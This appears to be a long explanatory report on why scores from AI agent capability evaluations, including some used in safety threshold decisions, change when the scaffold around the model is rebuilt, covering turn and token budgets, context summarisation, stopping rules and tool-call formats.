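# Reproducing AI capability evaluations when the agent loop is rebuilt

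## What an agent evaluation measures and what reproducing it means

An agent evaluation tests how well an AI system carries out tasks that take many steps, such as repairing a program, analysing a data set or finding a weakness in a computer network. The system, called an agent, combines a language model with a scaffold. The model takes in text and generates text. The scaffold is ordinary software that prompts the model, executes the actions called for in its output, feeds back the results and eventually ends the run. AI companies, academic groups and government institutes run these evaluations and usually publish the outcome as one number beside the model's name.

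Some of these numbers affect safety decisions. Several AI developers have written policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability (in cyberattacks or biological weapons, for example) at which the developer must add safeguards. They use evaluation scores, along with expert judgement and other kinds of test, to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Suppose a developer measures 20% on a set of hacking tasks and concludes that the model is far below the threshold, but an outside laboratory writes its own version of the test and measures 45%. The developer may have released a model with too few safeguards, or the laboratory may have measured something else. Nobody can tell which from the two scores alone, because the difference may come from details of the software around the model.

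### One run, step by step

In one example of a harmless task, a small Python package contains a function that computes the median of a list. The function returns a wrong value for lists of even length, so one of the package's tests fails, and the agent has to repair the function.

Before the model generates anything, the scaffold assembles a first prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists its contents for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: general instructions, tool definitions, a description of the sandbox (the isolated environment where commands run) and its permissions, the current directory and shell type, and finally the user's request. In the example, that request is a sentence or two about the failing test, but the rest of the prompt can be much longer. A coding agent's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start, can run to hundreds of lines, according to the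 programmer Simon Willison, and most such agents offer the model a dozen or more tools.

The model's first output might be a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool (here the shell) and supplies its arguments (here a command that runs the tests). The call has no effect until the scaffold parses it and runs the command in the sandbox. The scaffold then appends the call and the command's printed result to the context, which is the text that the model receives at each step. It sends back the whole context because the model keeps no memory between steps. The second output might be a command that prints the source file, the third an edit, and the fourth another run of the tests.

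Scaffolds differ in when they end the agent loop. Codex ends it as soon as the model generates a plain message with no tool call. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes two ways for a run to end in mini-swe-agent, a small scaffold from the makers of the coding benchmark SWE-bench: the output of a command begins with a completion marker, or the run reaches its cost or step limit. If mini-swe-agent cannot parse the model's output, it adds an error message to the conversation and continues the loop. Suppose the model generates "I have found the bug and will fix it next" with no command attached. Under the Codex rule the loop ends, and since an evaluation has no user to reply, the run is over with the bug still in the file. Under the mini-swe-agent rule the model gets an error message and another try.

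The last step is scoring. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes a run's trajectory, the full record of outputs, tool calls and results, from its outcome, the state of the environment when the run ends. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. Software repair is usually scored by the rule in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from popular Python projects. A solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. In the example, the grader therefore runs the package's tests on the repaired code, and the agent's closing message doesn't affect the score.

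The whole run fits into ten lines of pseudocode:

```
context = first_prompt(instructions, tool_definitions, task)
while within_limits(steps, tokens, cost, time):
    output = model(context, sampling_settings)
    context.append(output)
    call, error = parse(output)
    if error:  context.append(error); continue
    if finished(output, call):  break
    result = sandbox.run(call, timeout)
    context.append(shorten(result))
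score = grade(task, sandbox.final_state, output)
```

Real scaffolds depart from this in small ways (mini-swe-agent, for instance, checks for its marker after running the command rather than before). The loop is easy to write, but the functions it calls are harder to copy. Someone has to choose the wording of the first prompt, the strictness of the parser, the text of the error message, the length at which a long result gets cut, and limits such as the token budget, which caps the number of tokens (word fragments) the agent may process in one attempt. A description such as "the agent had a shell and a limit of 50 steps" fixes two of these choices and leaves the others to the reader.

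### The score as a function of its components

A little notation makes clear what the published number depends on. Let *T* be the set of tasks and let *g* be the scoring rule, which assigns a value (often 0 or 1) to each finished run. Then

```
S(M, H, E, b, a) = (1/|T|) · Σ over t in T of  Expected[ g(t, run) ]

where each run is a random draw, given
  M = model      H = scaffold      E = environment
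  b = token budget                 a = model access
```

The expectation is needed because the model samples its output at random, so the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators estimate the expectation from a limited number of runs, so even an exact repetition gives a slightly different figure.

The scoring rule also covers how an evaluator combines several attempts. Anthropic distinguishes the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds from the chance that all of them do. With a 75% success rate per attempt and three attempts, the first is about 98% and the second about 42%, so two accurate reports on the same agent could differ by this much.

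Model access, the last argument, covers how the scaffold reaches the model: the provider's interface, its settings and any processing on the provider's servers. In Codex, the scaffold sends a list of items, which OpenAI's server turns into the text that the model receives. The server fixes the order of the first three items and supplies the content of the system message, and Bolin points out that another implementation of the same interface could choose differently. The model's name doesn't reliably identify the version used either, because providers sometimes silently redirect a name to a newer version. For that reason, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, want the date of each run recorded.

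*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses control theory to explain why the scaffold matters so much. At step *t* the agent is in some state *s*, which includes everything in the context window and any stored memory. The model receives only *c(s)*, the part of the state that the scaffold puts into the prompt, and its next action is drawn at random from a distribution that depends only on *c(s)*. The scaffold then computes the next state from the action and the environment's response. A change in *c*, or in the way the scaffold passes on an error, therefore alters the input to every later step.

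Small differences compound over a long task. If an agent has a 99% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake at each step, it gets through 30 steps about 74% of the time. At 98% per step, it does so about 55% of the time. This calculation assumes that steps are independent and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Real agents do recover, but their recovery also depends on the scaffold's error messages and retries.

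"The model's score" is thus shorthand for *S* with four of its five arguments left out. Zhang and colleagues observe that people read the same number as a property of the model when they compare papers, as a sign of the field's progress when they follow a benchmark over time, and as a property of the agent when they choose what to deploy. They argue that only the last reading is well defined. Their position paper also makes the strong claim that, among models of similar strength, the scaffold often accounts for more of the difference in scores on long tasks than the model does. One can accept the notation without accepting this claim. The shorthand would do little harm in comparisons if all reasonable scaffolds ranked models the same way, but in their small grid of three models and three scaffolds, the ranking changed with the scaffold.

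They also address the objection that separating the two parts is artificial because nobody deploys a model without some scaffold. They accept this for deployment but not for comparisons between models. That distinction is hard to apply to safety decisions, because a developer who releases a model through an API releases *M*, and customers or attackers will supply their own *H*, which the evaluators may never have tried.

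### Two things with the name "harness"

Much of the literature calls the scaffold the "harness", but the same word also refers to the evaluation framework, the software that launches tasks, isolates them from each other, records the runs and scores them. Anthropic distinguishes the "agent harness (or scaffold)" from the "evaluation harness". Others use "harness" alone to mean only the agent's side, as Bolin does for Codex. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), also uses it this way. It defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness has six components: what the model can observe, what enters its context, the control loop, the actions it can take, stored state, and checks on its work. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* uses the word in both senses.

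"Scaffold" and "harness" also have narrower meanings. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) grew out of a researcher's complaint that the many explanations of the two words he had heard at a machine-learning conference did not agree. In its stricter definitions, the scaffold comprises the prompt, tool descriptions, output parsing and context handling, while the harness calls the model, handles the tool calls and ends the run. The glossary adds that product makers commonly use "harness" for everything except the model.

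"We used the same harness" can mean that two teams ran identical agents, or that they ran different agents inside the same framework. A reader trying to reproduce a result should expect the scores to match only in the first case. In this report, "scaffold" means everything on the agent's side, and "evaluation framework" means the rest.

An evaluation's code can keep the scaffold separate from the rest of the evaluation. An example in Meridian Labs' *Mini SWE Agent* documentation uses Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework, to define a task with four arguments: a dataset, a solver, a scorer and a sandbox. The solver is the scaffold, in this case mini-swe-agent. Someone could swap in another agent without changing the other three arguments.

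### Rerun, port and rebuild

An outside team can repeat an evaluation in three ways. In a rerun, it executes the original code and tries to hold every argument of *S* fixed. In a port, it moves the evaluation to another framework and can consult the original code for details such as how the parser handled a stray quotation mark. This changes the software that hosts the environment and the scoring, and often parts of *H*. In a rebuild, it writes a new agent loop from a description, such as a paper's methods section, without reusing any of the original loop's code. The new scaffold replaces *H* and is meant to be equivalent to it.

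People often write their own scaffold because they can't run the original, though most would rather use existing code. A company may treat its scaffold as a trade secret, or may fear that publishing the hacking tasks and the agent together would help attackers. Published code may also depend on a job scheduler, a store of container images or a model endpoint that exists only inside the company. Codex has a mild form of this dependence. Its code is public, but when a conversation grows too long, the scaffold sends it to OpenAI's server to be condensed, and part of the result is encrypted, so outsiders can't read or rewrite that step. Other teams use one framework for all their evaluations and find it easier to write a new scaffold than to adapt someone else's.

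Some teams rebuild the agent loop on purpose, as a check, because rerunning the original code repeats its bugs. If the first team's parser silently dropped every tenth tool call, a rerun will drop them too, and the score will appear confirmed.

The descriptions available for rebuilding an agent loop often lack detail. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two reports on SWE-bench Verified whose scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. One report had used the benchmark's official agent loop and the other a custom one. The official loop had meanwhile received a new version tag, so it was not clear which version the first report meant. After an afternoon with both reports and the code, they still could not tell whether the scores were comparable. They then rated twelve benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how much they disclose. Eight papers on agent benchmarks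 averaged 0.38, and four on older question-and-answer or coding tests averaged 0.66. None of the eight identified its environment by a digest, which is a fingerprint computed from the exact contents of a software image. Some gave a name and tag, which anyone with access can later attach to different contents.

These averages deserve some caution. A single auditor scored each paper once, and the original SWE-bench paper got zero for its scaffold partly because it prompted models directly and had no scaffold to describe. The finding that digests are missing depends less on the auditor's judgement.

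Computer science has established terms for different kinds of repetition, and they help to say what a rebuild can test. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a learned society that publishes many of the field's journals and proceedings, awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. In ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* the definitions turn on artifacts, meaning digital objects such as software, scripts and data:

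- Repeatability: researchers can reliably repeat their own computation.
- Reproducibility: an independent group can obtain the same result with the authors' own artifacts.
- Replicability: an independent group can obtain the same result with artifacts that it develops completely independently.

ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020, so a computing paper from before the change may call "replicated" what ACM now calls "reproduced". ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) attributes the change to a recommendation by the National Information Standards Organization that computing follow the usage of other sciences.

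A rerun by the original team tests repeatability, and a rerun by outsiders tests reproducibility. A port comes close to testing reproducibility, but the longer definition of that term requires the same measuring system under the same operating conditions, and a new framework is arguably a new measuring system. A rebuild generally tests replicability only for the scaffold, because the team usually keeps the original tasks and scoring code and queries the same company's model. Such a study would probably earn the lesser badge, "Results Reproduced", which, as quoted in sysartifacts' *Badges*, applies to a later study "using, in part, artifacts provided by the author". For the other badge, the organisers of the software-engineering conference FSE quote the condition "without the use of author-supplied artifacts", which a rebuild with borrowed tasks does not meet.

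If the rebuilt agent scores about the same as the original, the score probably didn't depend on an incidental detail of the first team's loop, and the written description was good enough to work from. A match doesn't rule out errors in the shared scoring code, because a faulty test would distort both scores in the same way. A mismatch is harder to interpret. The description may have left something out, the new team may have made a mistake, the original loop may have had a bug, the provider may have changed the model, or the whole gap may be due to chance.

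A reproduced score does not have to match the original exactly. In *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), the earlier version of its policy, ACM asks for agreement within a tolerance acceptable for the type of experiment, and adds that differences should not change a paper's main claims. In a safety evaluation, the main claim is often that a score is below some level. If that level is 50%, a rebuild that scores five points higher overturns the claim if the original score was 48%, but not if it was 20%.

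## The control loop: turns, budgets, context and stopping

The control loop sets how long an agent works, how much of its earlier work the model receives at each step, and when an answer becomes final. A team that rebuilds the loop usually has to make most of these decisions itself. Some barely affect the score, but others can change it by ten points or more.

### How a scaffold counts a step

Many evaluation agents use a simple loop called ReAct ("reasoning and acting"), in which the model generates some reasoning before each action. The pseudocode in the previous section is an example. Each cycle takes one model call, so a limit of 50 steps seems to mean at most 50 model calls.

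The amount of work a turn limit allows depends on how many commands a single output can contain. According to *RoadmapBench* (2026), the scaffold Terminus 2 requires the model to batch multiple commands into one structured response per turn, while the scaffold OpenHands takes one action per turn. If the model batches three commands per response, 50 turns allow 150 commands in Terminus 2 and 50 in OpenHands. A rebuilder who replaces a batching loop with a one-command loop and keeps the same limit therefore gives the agent fewer commands, which should lower the score on long tasks. A similar mismatch, between a step limit and a message limit, arose in the joint Singapore–Korea test covered in a later section.

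Triframe, a scaffold from the AI evaluation organisation METR, departs further from the simple loop. One subagent (a separate call to the model with its own prompt) advises on what to do next, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals before the scaffold acts. If this takes one call for advice, three for proposals and two for ratings, each executed action takes six model calls, and a "step" could mean either the action or the call. A ReAct rebuild with the same token budget could execute several times as many actions, but it would execute whatever the model generated first. With the same limit on actions, the rebuild would use far fewer tokens and lose the selection among proposals. Whether the score rises or falls therefore depends on whether careful selection or repeated attempts help more on the tasks.

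*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared two agent designs on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. A simple reactive loop made about three times as many tool calls as a scaffold that plans first and then executes, and generated about 65% more output tokens. An equal limit on tool calls would therefore stop the reactive loop much sooner.

The number of turns is also a poor guide to how much text the model processes. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on the same 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, for a total of 300 runs. They kept the task instructions, tests, model gateway, 15-minute time limit and most of the system prompt constant. Each pair of figures in the table gives Qwen 3.6 Plus first and MiniMax M2.5 second.

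| Scaffold | Pass rate | Average turns | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% / 38% | 18 / 25 | 28,000 / 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% / 46% | 26 / 24 | 841,000 / 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% / 46% | 22 / 27 | 1,148,000 / 1,547,000 |

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose but took only slightly more turns. With the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points, so even that gap is barely distinguishable from chance.

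The 40-fold ratio is somewhat suspect. It divides the tokens of all 50 runs by the number of solved tasks, and for Goose it relies on a single total that the scaffold reports. This works out to about 13,500 tokens per run for Goose with Qwen, or roughly 750 per turn. A scaffold that sends the whole context at every step is unlikely to use so few, because the system prompt and tool definitions alone often take more. Goose's total may leave out repeated input that the other totals include. Vats and Golev list token accounting among the likely causes of the gap, but they consider the ratio robust.

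*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a much smaller difference in token use between scaffolds on 642 software tasks. Kimi K3 spent 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 spent 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three scaffolds tested. A token budget that suits one scaffold may still be too small for another, but the difference is probably closer to a factor of 2 than 40 when everyone counts tokens the same way.

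### Limits on turns, time and tokens

People who rebuild an agent loop often cannot copy the original limits because published descriptions omit them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 sources, mainly benchmark papers, company announcements and leaderboards, and found no stated token budget in 69%, no time limit in 77% and no turn limit in 93%. Readers can't tell whether these evaluations had no such limits or didn't report them.

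Someone rebuilding the loop will probably fall back on a default turn limit, and defaults vary widely. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) lists 500 steps as the default for OpenHands, whereas Vats and Golev ran it with a limit of 40. They gave Goose the same limit, but OpenCode offered no turn limit through their evaluation framework, so only a time limit could cut it off. Between 12% and 29% of OpenCode's runs went past 40 turns, and most of these were failing anyway, so a cap of 40 would have saved money and lost few solved tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* similarly reports that the median failed run generated 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median solved run. A tighter limit lowers the score, but usually by less than the share of runs it cuts short.

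Time limits can matter more, because they also penalise slow programs and slow model responses. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing the memory and agent-time limits from Terminal-Bench 2, another set of command-line tasks, raised pass rates by roughly 5–10% across models. Both limits were removed together, so the figure doesn't show the effect of the time limit alone.

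### What a larger token budget buys

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran six models on five benchmarks in their main experiment. The models were released between May 2025 and March 2026, and all used the same ReAct-style scaffold. The researchers gave each run 5 to 30 million tokens, summarised the context when it grew long, and let the agent submit up to 999 answers. Each model attempted each task five times without feedback and five times being told whether each answer was correct. The researchers also included existing AISI data on 71 hacking puzzles, with up to 50 million tokens per run, and on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with up to 100 million.

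They computed a curve rather than a single score:

```
S_i(t) = s_i   if t ≥ k_i,   otherwise 0
curve(t) = (1/N) · Σ over runs i of S_i(t)

s_i = best score that run i ever reaches
k_i = tokens used when run i first reaches it
```

One long run therefore provides a data point for every smaller budget. The curve cannot fall by construction, so it doesn't capture cases where an agent finds the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one.

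The table compares the budget that published evaluations usually allow with the budget in the experiment. Where a budget is given as a range, the gain is calculated from the upper end.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
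| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains have margins of error of more than ten points either way, and FrontierMath has only twelve tasks, so 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. The paper's abstract lists TerminalBench among the benchmarks where larger budgets help substantially, but the gain there over the largest usual budget is small. A rebuilder who chose the smallest usual budget would lose more than these figures show. On the hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, although a gain of one point per tenfold increase in tokens was enough to count as "still improving".

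The paper also argues that a fixed budget increasingly understates newer models. Its most direct evidence is the slope of the curve after a model has begun to solve tasks, meaning the points gained for each tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between this slope and release date, which would be 1 if every later model had a steeper slope. It was 0.94 on the hacking puzzles, 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and between −0.07 and 0.20 on the other three benchmarks in this analysis. The claim thus has clear support on three of the six benchmarks, and two of those three results are based on six models each. Newer models also tended to start solving tasks at lower budgets on all six benchmarks, so tests with a small budget still capture part of their progress.

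A token limit that was adequate for last year's model can be too low for this year's. An outside team that reuses the old limit in its rebuild would underestimate the new model and might also report a smaller difference between the two models than it would find with a larger budget.

### Whether the agent knows what remains

Some scaffolds tell the model how many tokens, turns or minutes it has left, and others stop the run without warning. Someone rebuilding the loop from a written description will probably copy the limit but omit the countdown, since few methods sections reproduce the messages sent between steps. Omitting it should lower scores on tasks where the agent can submit a partial or provisional answer before the run ends.

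*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on CORE-Bench v1.1, whose 39 tasks require an agent to run a research paper's code and report a result. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in the scaffold Claude Code, diagnosed a bug and computed the correct value, but the 45-minute limit expired before the scaffold collected the answer. A warning at 40 minutes might have saved the run, but it could hurt performance on other tasks if it pushed the model into a hasty answer or away from a slow but correct method. Both effects are inferences, not results from comparing runs with and without a warning.

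A token countdown also makes estimates of performance at smaller budgets less reliable when they are taken from one long run. The first two million tokens of a ten-million-token run match a run capped at two million only if the agent behaves the same way under both limits. An agent shown that it has eight million tokens left may explore for longer before it submits anything.

### When the context fills

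On a long task, the conversation eventually exceeds the model's context window. The scaffold can then end the run, delete old material or replace it with a summary (compaction). A loop that does none of these will fail, so a rebuilder who forgets this step will get lower scores on long tasks but see no difference on short ones. *Three Roles, One Model* (2026) reports that a small, compressed model stopped having context-length failures after the researchers added a summarisation module, along with other aids.

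The point at which summarisation starts also varies, and descriptions of it are easy to misread. McFadyen and colleagues used the default method of the evaluation framework Inspect and triggered it when the context exceeded 130,000 tokens. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports a threshold of 131,000 tokens for two models in Terminus 2, but this figure apparently counts free tokens rather than used ones. The evaluators had raised the threshold to this value because summarisation was starting too late to leave room for another turn, and a higher threshold makes it start earlier only if it counts free tokens. With an input limit of about 254,000 tokens, summarisation would then start at roughly 123,000 used tokens, close to McFadyen and colleagues' setting. But a rebuilder who misread the default of 8,000 free tokens as 8,000 used tokens would have an agent that summarises almost constantly.

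Every summary risks losing a file name, an error message or a failed idea that the agent will then try again. Summarising later keeps more detail but uses up the token budget faster, because the scaffold sends the whole context at each step. If the budget counts input tokens, as it does in the AISI experiment, an agent with 130,000 tokens of context uses up a million tokens in eight steps, while one with 20,000 takes 50 steps. A rebuilder who counts only output tokens against the budget gives the agent far more steps, and this alone can raise the score. Some scaffolds don't compact the context at all. The OpenHands configuration in *Finding the Right Fit*, for example, had a window of a million tokens and no condensation.

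### Errors and replies without an action

Some loops, such as Codex's, stop when the model returns no tool call, so a progress comment can end the evaluation early. A rebuild with this rule will score lower than an original that prompts the model to continue, especially with models that comment on their progress. Tool calls that the scaffold cannot parse raise the same issue, which the next section covers. Prompting the model to continue uses more tokens. Vats and Golev counted turns in which the agent neither changed a file nor issued a new command, and found about two per task in OpenCode, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 in Goose.

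Anyone rebuilding the loop must also decide how long a command may run. The AISI scaffold stopped any tool call after 180 seconds, returned an error and let the agent carry on. The mini-swe-agent scaffold, as configured in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, kills commands after 30 seconds. For two of the three models, its scores were close to those of two scaffolds with no such limit, and the third model scored lowest in one of the scaffolds without the limit. A 30-second limit would be expected to lower scores on tasks with slow builds or tests, but the agents may have found ways around it, or the tasks may have needed few slow commands.

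Evaluators must also decide how to score infrastructure failures, such as a sandbox that does not start. *Finding the Right Fit* reran such tasks and counted the last run. Vats and Golev counted them as unsolved, which lowered the score by up to two points for each combination of scaffold and model, since one task in 50 failed this way in each. Rerunning raises the score, provided that ordinary failures are not rerun too.

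A run can end abnormally and still pass its task. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that more than a third of runs with one scaffold, DeepSeek Harness, ended abnormally on Terminal-Bench 2. Seven of those runs still received full credit because the grader checked the work left in the sandbox. A rebuilder who gave every abnormal run a zero would lower the score by about two points, since there were 356 runs in total (89 tasks with four attempts each).

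### How many answers the agent may submit

Most benchmarks accept one answer per run. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much performance rose from an agent's first submission to its best after further submissions. The rise was largest on Humanity's Last Exam (17.3 points), followed by SWE-Bench Pro (14.4), HealthBench (14.2), TerminalBench (10.4) and FrontierMath (6.4). These effects are among the largest of any control decision in the experiment, and someone rebuilding the loop can produce them by changing one line.

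Feedback accounts for part of the gain from extra submissions. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25.2 points when the agent received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success.

The gain without feedback comes partly from the scoring rule. The agent received credit if any of its submissions was correct, even if it later changed its answer. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it. A rebuilder who allows several submissions also needs to copy the rule for choosing among them.

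Splitting the same token budget into ten separate runs, and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded, raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath the average rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Mathematical research problems seem to need a single long attempt, while another guess at an expert question takes few tokens.

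### What ends a run

A large token budget has no effect if another rule stops the run first. The AISI scaffold had a repetition guard. When an agent made three or more submissions in a row with no other tool call between them (on FrontierMath, other calls could come between them), a second language model judged whether the answers were equivalent, and the run ended if they were. This guard ended at least 99.5% of runs on HealthBench, so the ten-million-token limit almost never applied there. On TerminalBench without feedback, 34.5% of runs exhausted their tokens. The flat curve on HealthBench therefore reflects runs that were stopped because the agent repeated itself. A rebuild without the guard would cost more and might score slightly higher, if some agents eventually stopped repeating themselves.

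Vats and Golev sorted failed runs by how they ended and argue that each scaffold fails in a characteristic way with both models. Goose tended to stop when stuck, OpenHands-SDK tended to accept plausible but wrong solutions or run out of turns, and OpenCode tended to run out of time. Their counts support this only in part. OpenHands-SDK was the only scaffold that accepted wrong solutions, six with one model and eight with the other. But the largest group of OpenCode failures, 15 and 16 runs, fell into the same category as most of Goose's, and OpenCode could not run out of turns because it had no turn limit. In four of the six scaffold-model combinations, the breakdown also shows one or two fewer solved tasks than the published pass rates imply. The safest conclusion is that OpenHands-SDK fails differently from the other two.

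The strongest evidence that a scaffold can hide a model's abilities comes from CORE-Bench v1.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 20 of the 39 tasks in a scaffold called CORE-Agent, and Nadgir and colleagues found that it passed each of the other 19 in at least one other scaffold. That is a lenient test, because they ran the model eight times in Codex CLI with various settings and once in a third scaffold. But luck cannot explain the result, because the default Codex CLI run at the same reasoning effort failed only two tasks in total, so it solved at least 17 of the 19.

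Nadgir and colleagues attribute the failures to constraints in the scaffold rather than to the difficulty of the tasks. In one case CORE-Agent's output format ended the run before the intended analysis started, and they say Codex CLI gave the model enough iterations to finish. Yet CORE-Agent had the looser nominal limits, at five hours and 200 steps, while Codex CLI allowed only 45 minutes. GPT-5.4 exchanged about 36 messages per run in CORE-Agent whether it passed or failed, so the step limit did not cause its failures. Of CORE-Agent's 26 failures across three models, 14 came from a wrong metric or computation and only three from timeouts. In OpenCode, nine of 20 failures were timeouts. At least two of GPT-5.4's failures also began with broken links to the task's files, a fault in the environment, although Opus 4.6 repaired the links on one of these tasks in the same scaffold.

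Even updating a scaffold can change how soon the agent stops. With GPT-5.1, accuracy was about 40% higher in Codex CLI version 0.122 than in version 0.130.0. Runs in the newer version contained about two-thirds as many commands and a quarter as many output tokens. A team that installed the latest release to check the published score would have measured an agent that did much less work, even though the model and scaffold names were the same.

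## Prompts and the tool interface

The model receives everything as text from the scaffold, so anyone who rebuilds an agent loop has to write text for the model as well as code. The wording affects which actions the model tries and whether the scaffold can execute them.

### What the model receives

Besides the instructions and the task, each prompt contains what Zhang and colleagues call the tool catalogue. An entry in it has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which lists the arguments and their types. For the agent that repairs the median function, the entry for the shell might be:

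```
name:         shell
description:  Run a command in the project directory and return its output.
arguments:    command (text, required), timeout (seconds, optional)
```

The description works as an instruction. If it also included "Use this tool for all file edits", the model would probably edit files differently. Programmers sometimes write such instructions without meaning to. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that runs seven existing agent benchmarks through one shared scaffold. The framework generates each catalogue entry from a Python function, including the explanatory comment at the top, so a programmer who tidies up that comment also changes the prompt.

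*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) distinguishes a benchmark's own instructions from the text that the scaffold adds, such as demonstrations, action formats and advice on recovering from errors. A rebuilder can usually copy the benchmark's instructions word for word from the dataset, but has to get the scaffold's text from the original team or invent it.

### Two readings of one description

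Suppose a paper says only this about its tools: "The agent could run shell commands and edit files. We truncated long outputs and returned an error for invalid calls." Two teams could follow this description faithfully and still send the model different text.

| Detail | Rebuild A | Rebuild B |
|---|---|---|
| File editing | Replaces one exact passage with another | Overwrites the whole file |
| Long output | Keeps the first 10,000 characters | Keeps the first and last 5,000 characters |
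| Command that prints nothing | Returns an empty string | Returns "Finished, exit code 0" |
| Invalid call | Returns "Invalid tool call" | Names the missing argument and lists the expected ones |

Many test programs print their summary of failures at the end. If the full output exceeds 10,000 characters, Rebuild A cuts off the summary, and the model needs another command to find out which test failed. Rebuild A also returns an empty string when a command prints nothing, which leaves it unclear whether the command worked, and its error message includes no hint about how to correct a call. In Rebuild B, changing one line means overwriting the whole file, which uses many tokens when the file is long and risks altering other lines. These differences would hardly matter for the median function, but their effects could accumulate over a hundred steps.

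Zhu and colleagues describe a case in which the surrounding text seems to have determined the outcome. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a question from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a tool-use benchmark. The agent had to find the current headmistress of the school a football coach had attended. The question, model, live search service and search functions were the same in BFCL's original scaffold and the shared one. In the original scaffold, the agent answered "I do not know" after three of its 20 allowed steps, although it had already found the coach's name. In the shared scaffold, it found the headmistress in five steps, or in eight when the search results came without text snippets.

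BFCL's system prompt for this question had three sentences, which specified the answer format and the exact reply to give if the agent did not know the answer. The agent's final output matched that reply. The shared scaffold's prompt was about 120 lines long and included a worked example with two successive searches. That scaffold ended the run only when the agent called a special answer tool, so a plain "I do not know" would not have stopped it. Zhu and colleagues call their comparison diagnostic rather than causal because the prompt, memory format, error messages and ending rule all changed together. The comparison also covers only one question. However, someone rebuilding the loop might easily have left out the sentence about not knowing as a formatting detail, which would have removed the agent's easiest way to give up.

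### Structured calls and commands in plain text

Developers train most recent models to produce tool calls in a specific format. A scaffold that relies on this training, known as native tool calling, sends the tool catalogue to the provider's interface. The provider's software puts the catalogue into the form that the model was trained on and turns the model's call into structured data. Alternatively, the scaffold can define its own format in the prompt and search the model's output for it. The same action might reach the scaffold in either form:

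```
structured:   {"name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": "pytest tests/"}}

plain text:   I will run the tests first.
              ACTION: pytest tests/
```

A text parser needs a rule for output that contains two ACTION lines, puts the word in bold, or spreads a command over several lines. A strict parser will reject usable commands, while a lenient one may run a command that the model mentioned only as an example. Structured calls avoid most of these problems, but the model can leave out a required argument or invent a tool, and it has to escape the quotation marks and line breaks in a long script.

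Changing the format can substantially affect a score, as Zhu and colleagues found when they compared published benchmark scores with scores from their shared scaffold. The table gives some of the largest changes, in percent.

| Model | Task set | Published score | Shared scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AgentBench, databases | 36.7 | 63.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | AgentBench, databases | 13.0 | 55.5 |
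| Llama-2-70B | AgentBench, card game | 21.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | τ-bench, retail service | 20.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | τ-bench, retail service | 61.2 | 28.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | τ²-bench, retail service | 81.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MultiAgentBench, bargaining | 72.1 | 38.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain of 26.6 points on database tasks is the clearest case of a parser having lowered a score. Zhu and colleagues kept the original tool functions and scoring rule for these tasks. Based on the run records, most of the gain seems to have come from replacing a text format with structured calls, so the original score partly measured how well an old model could follow an unfamiliar format.

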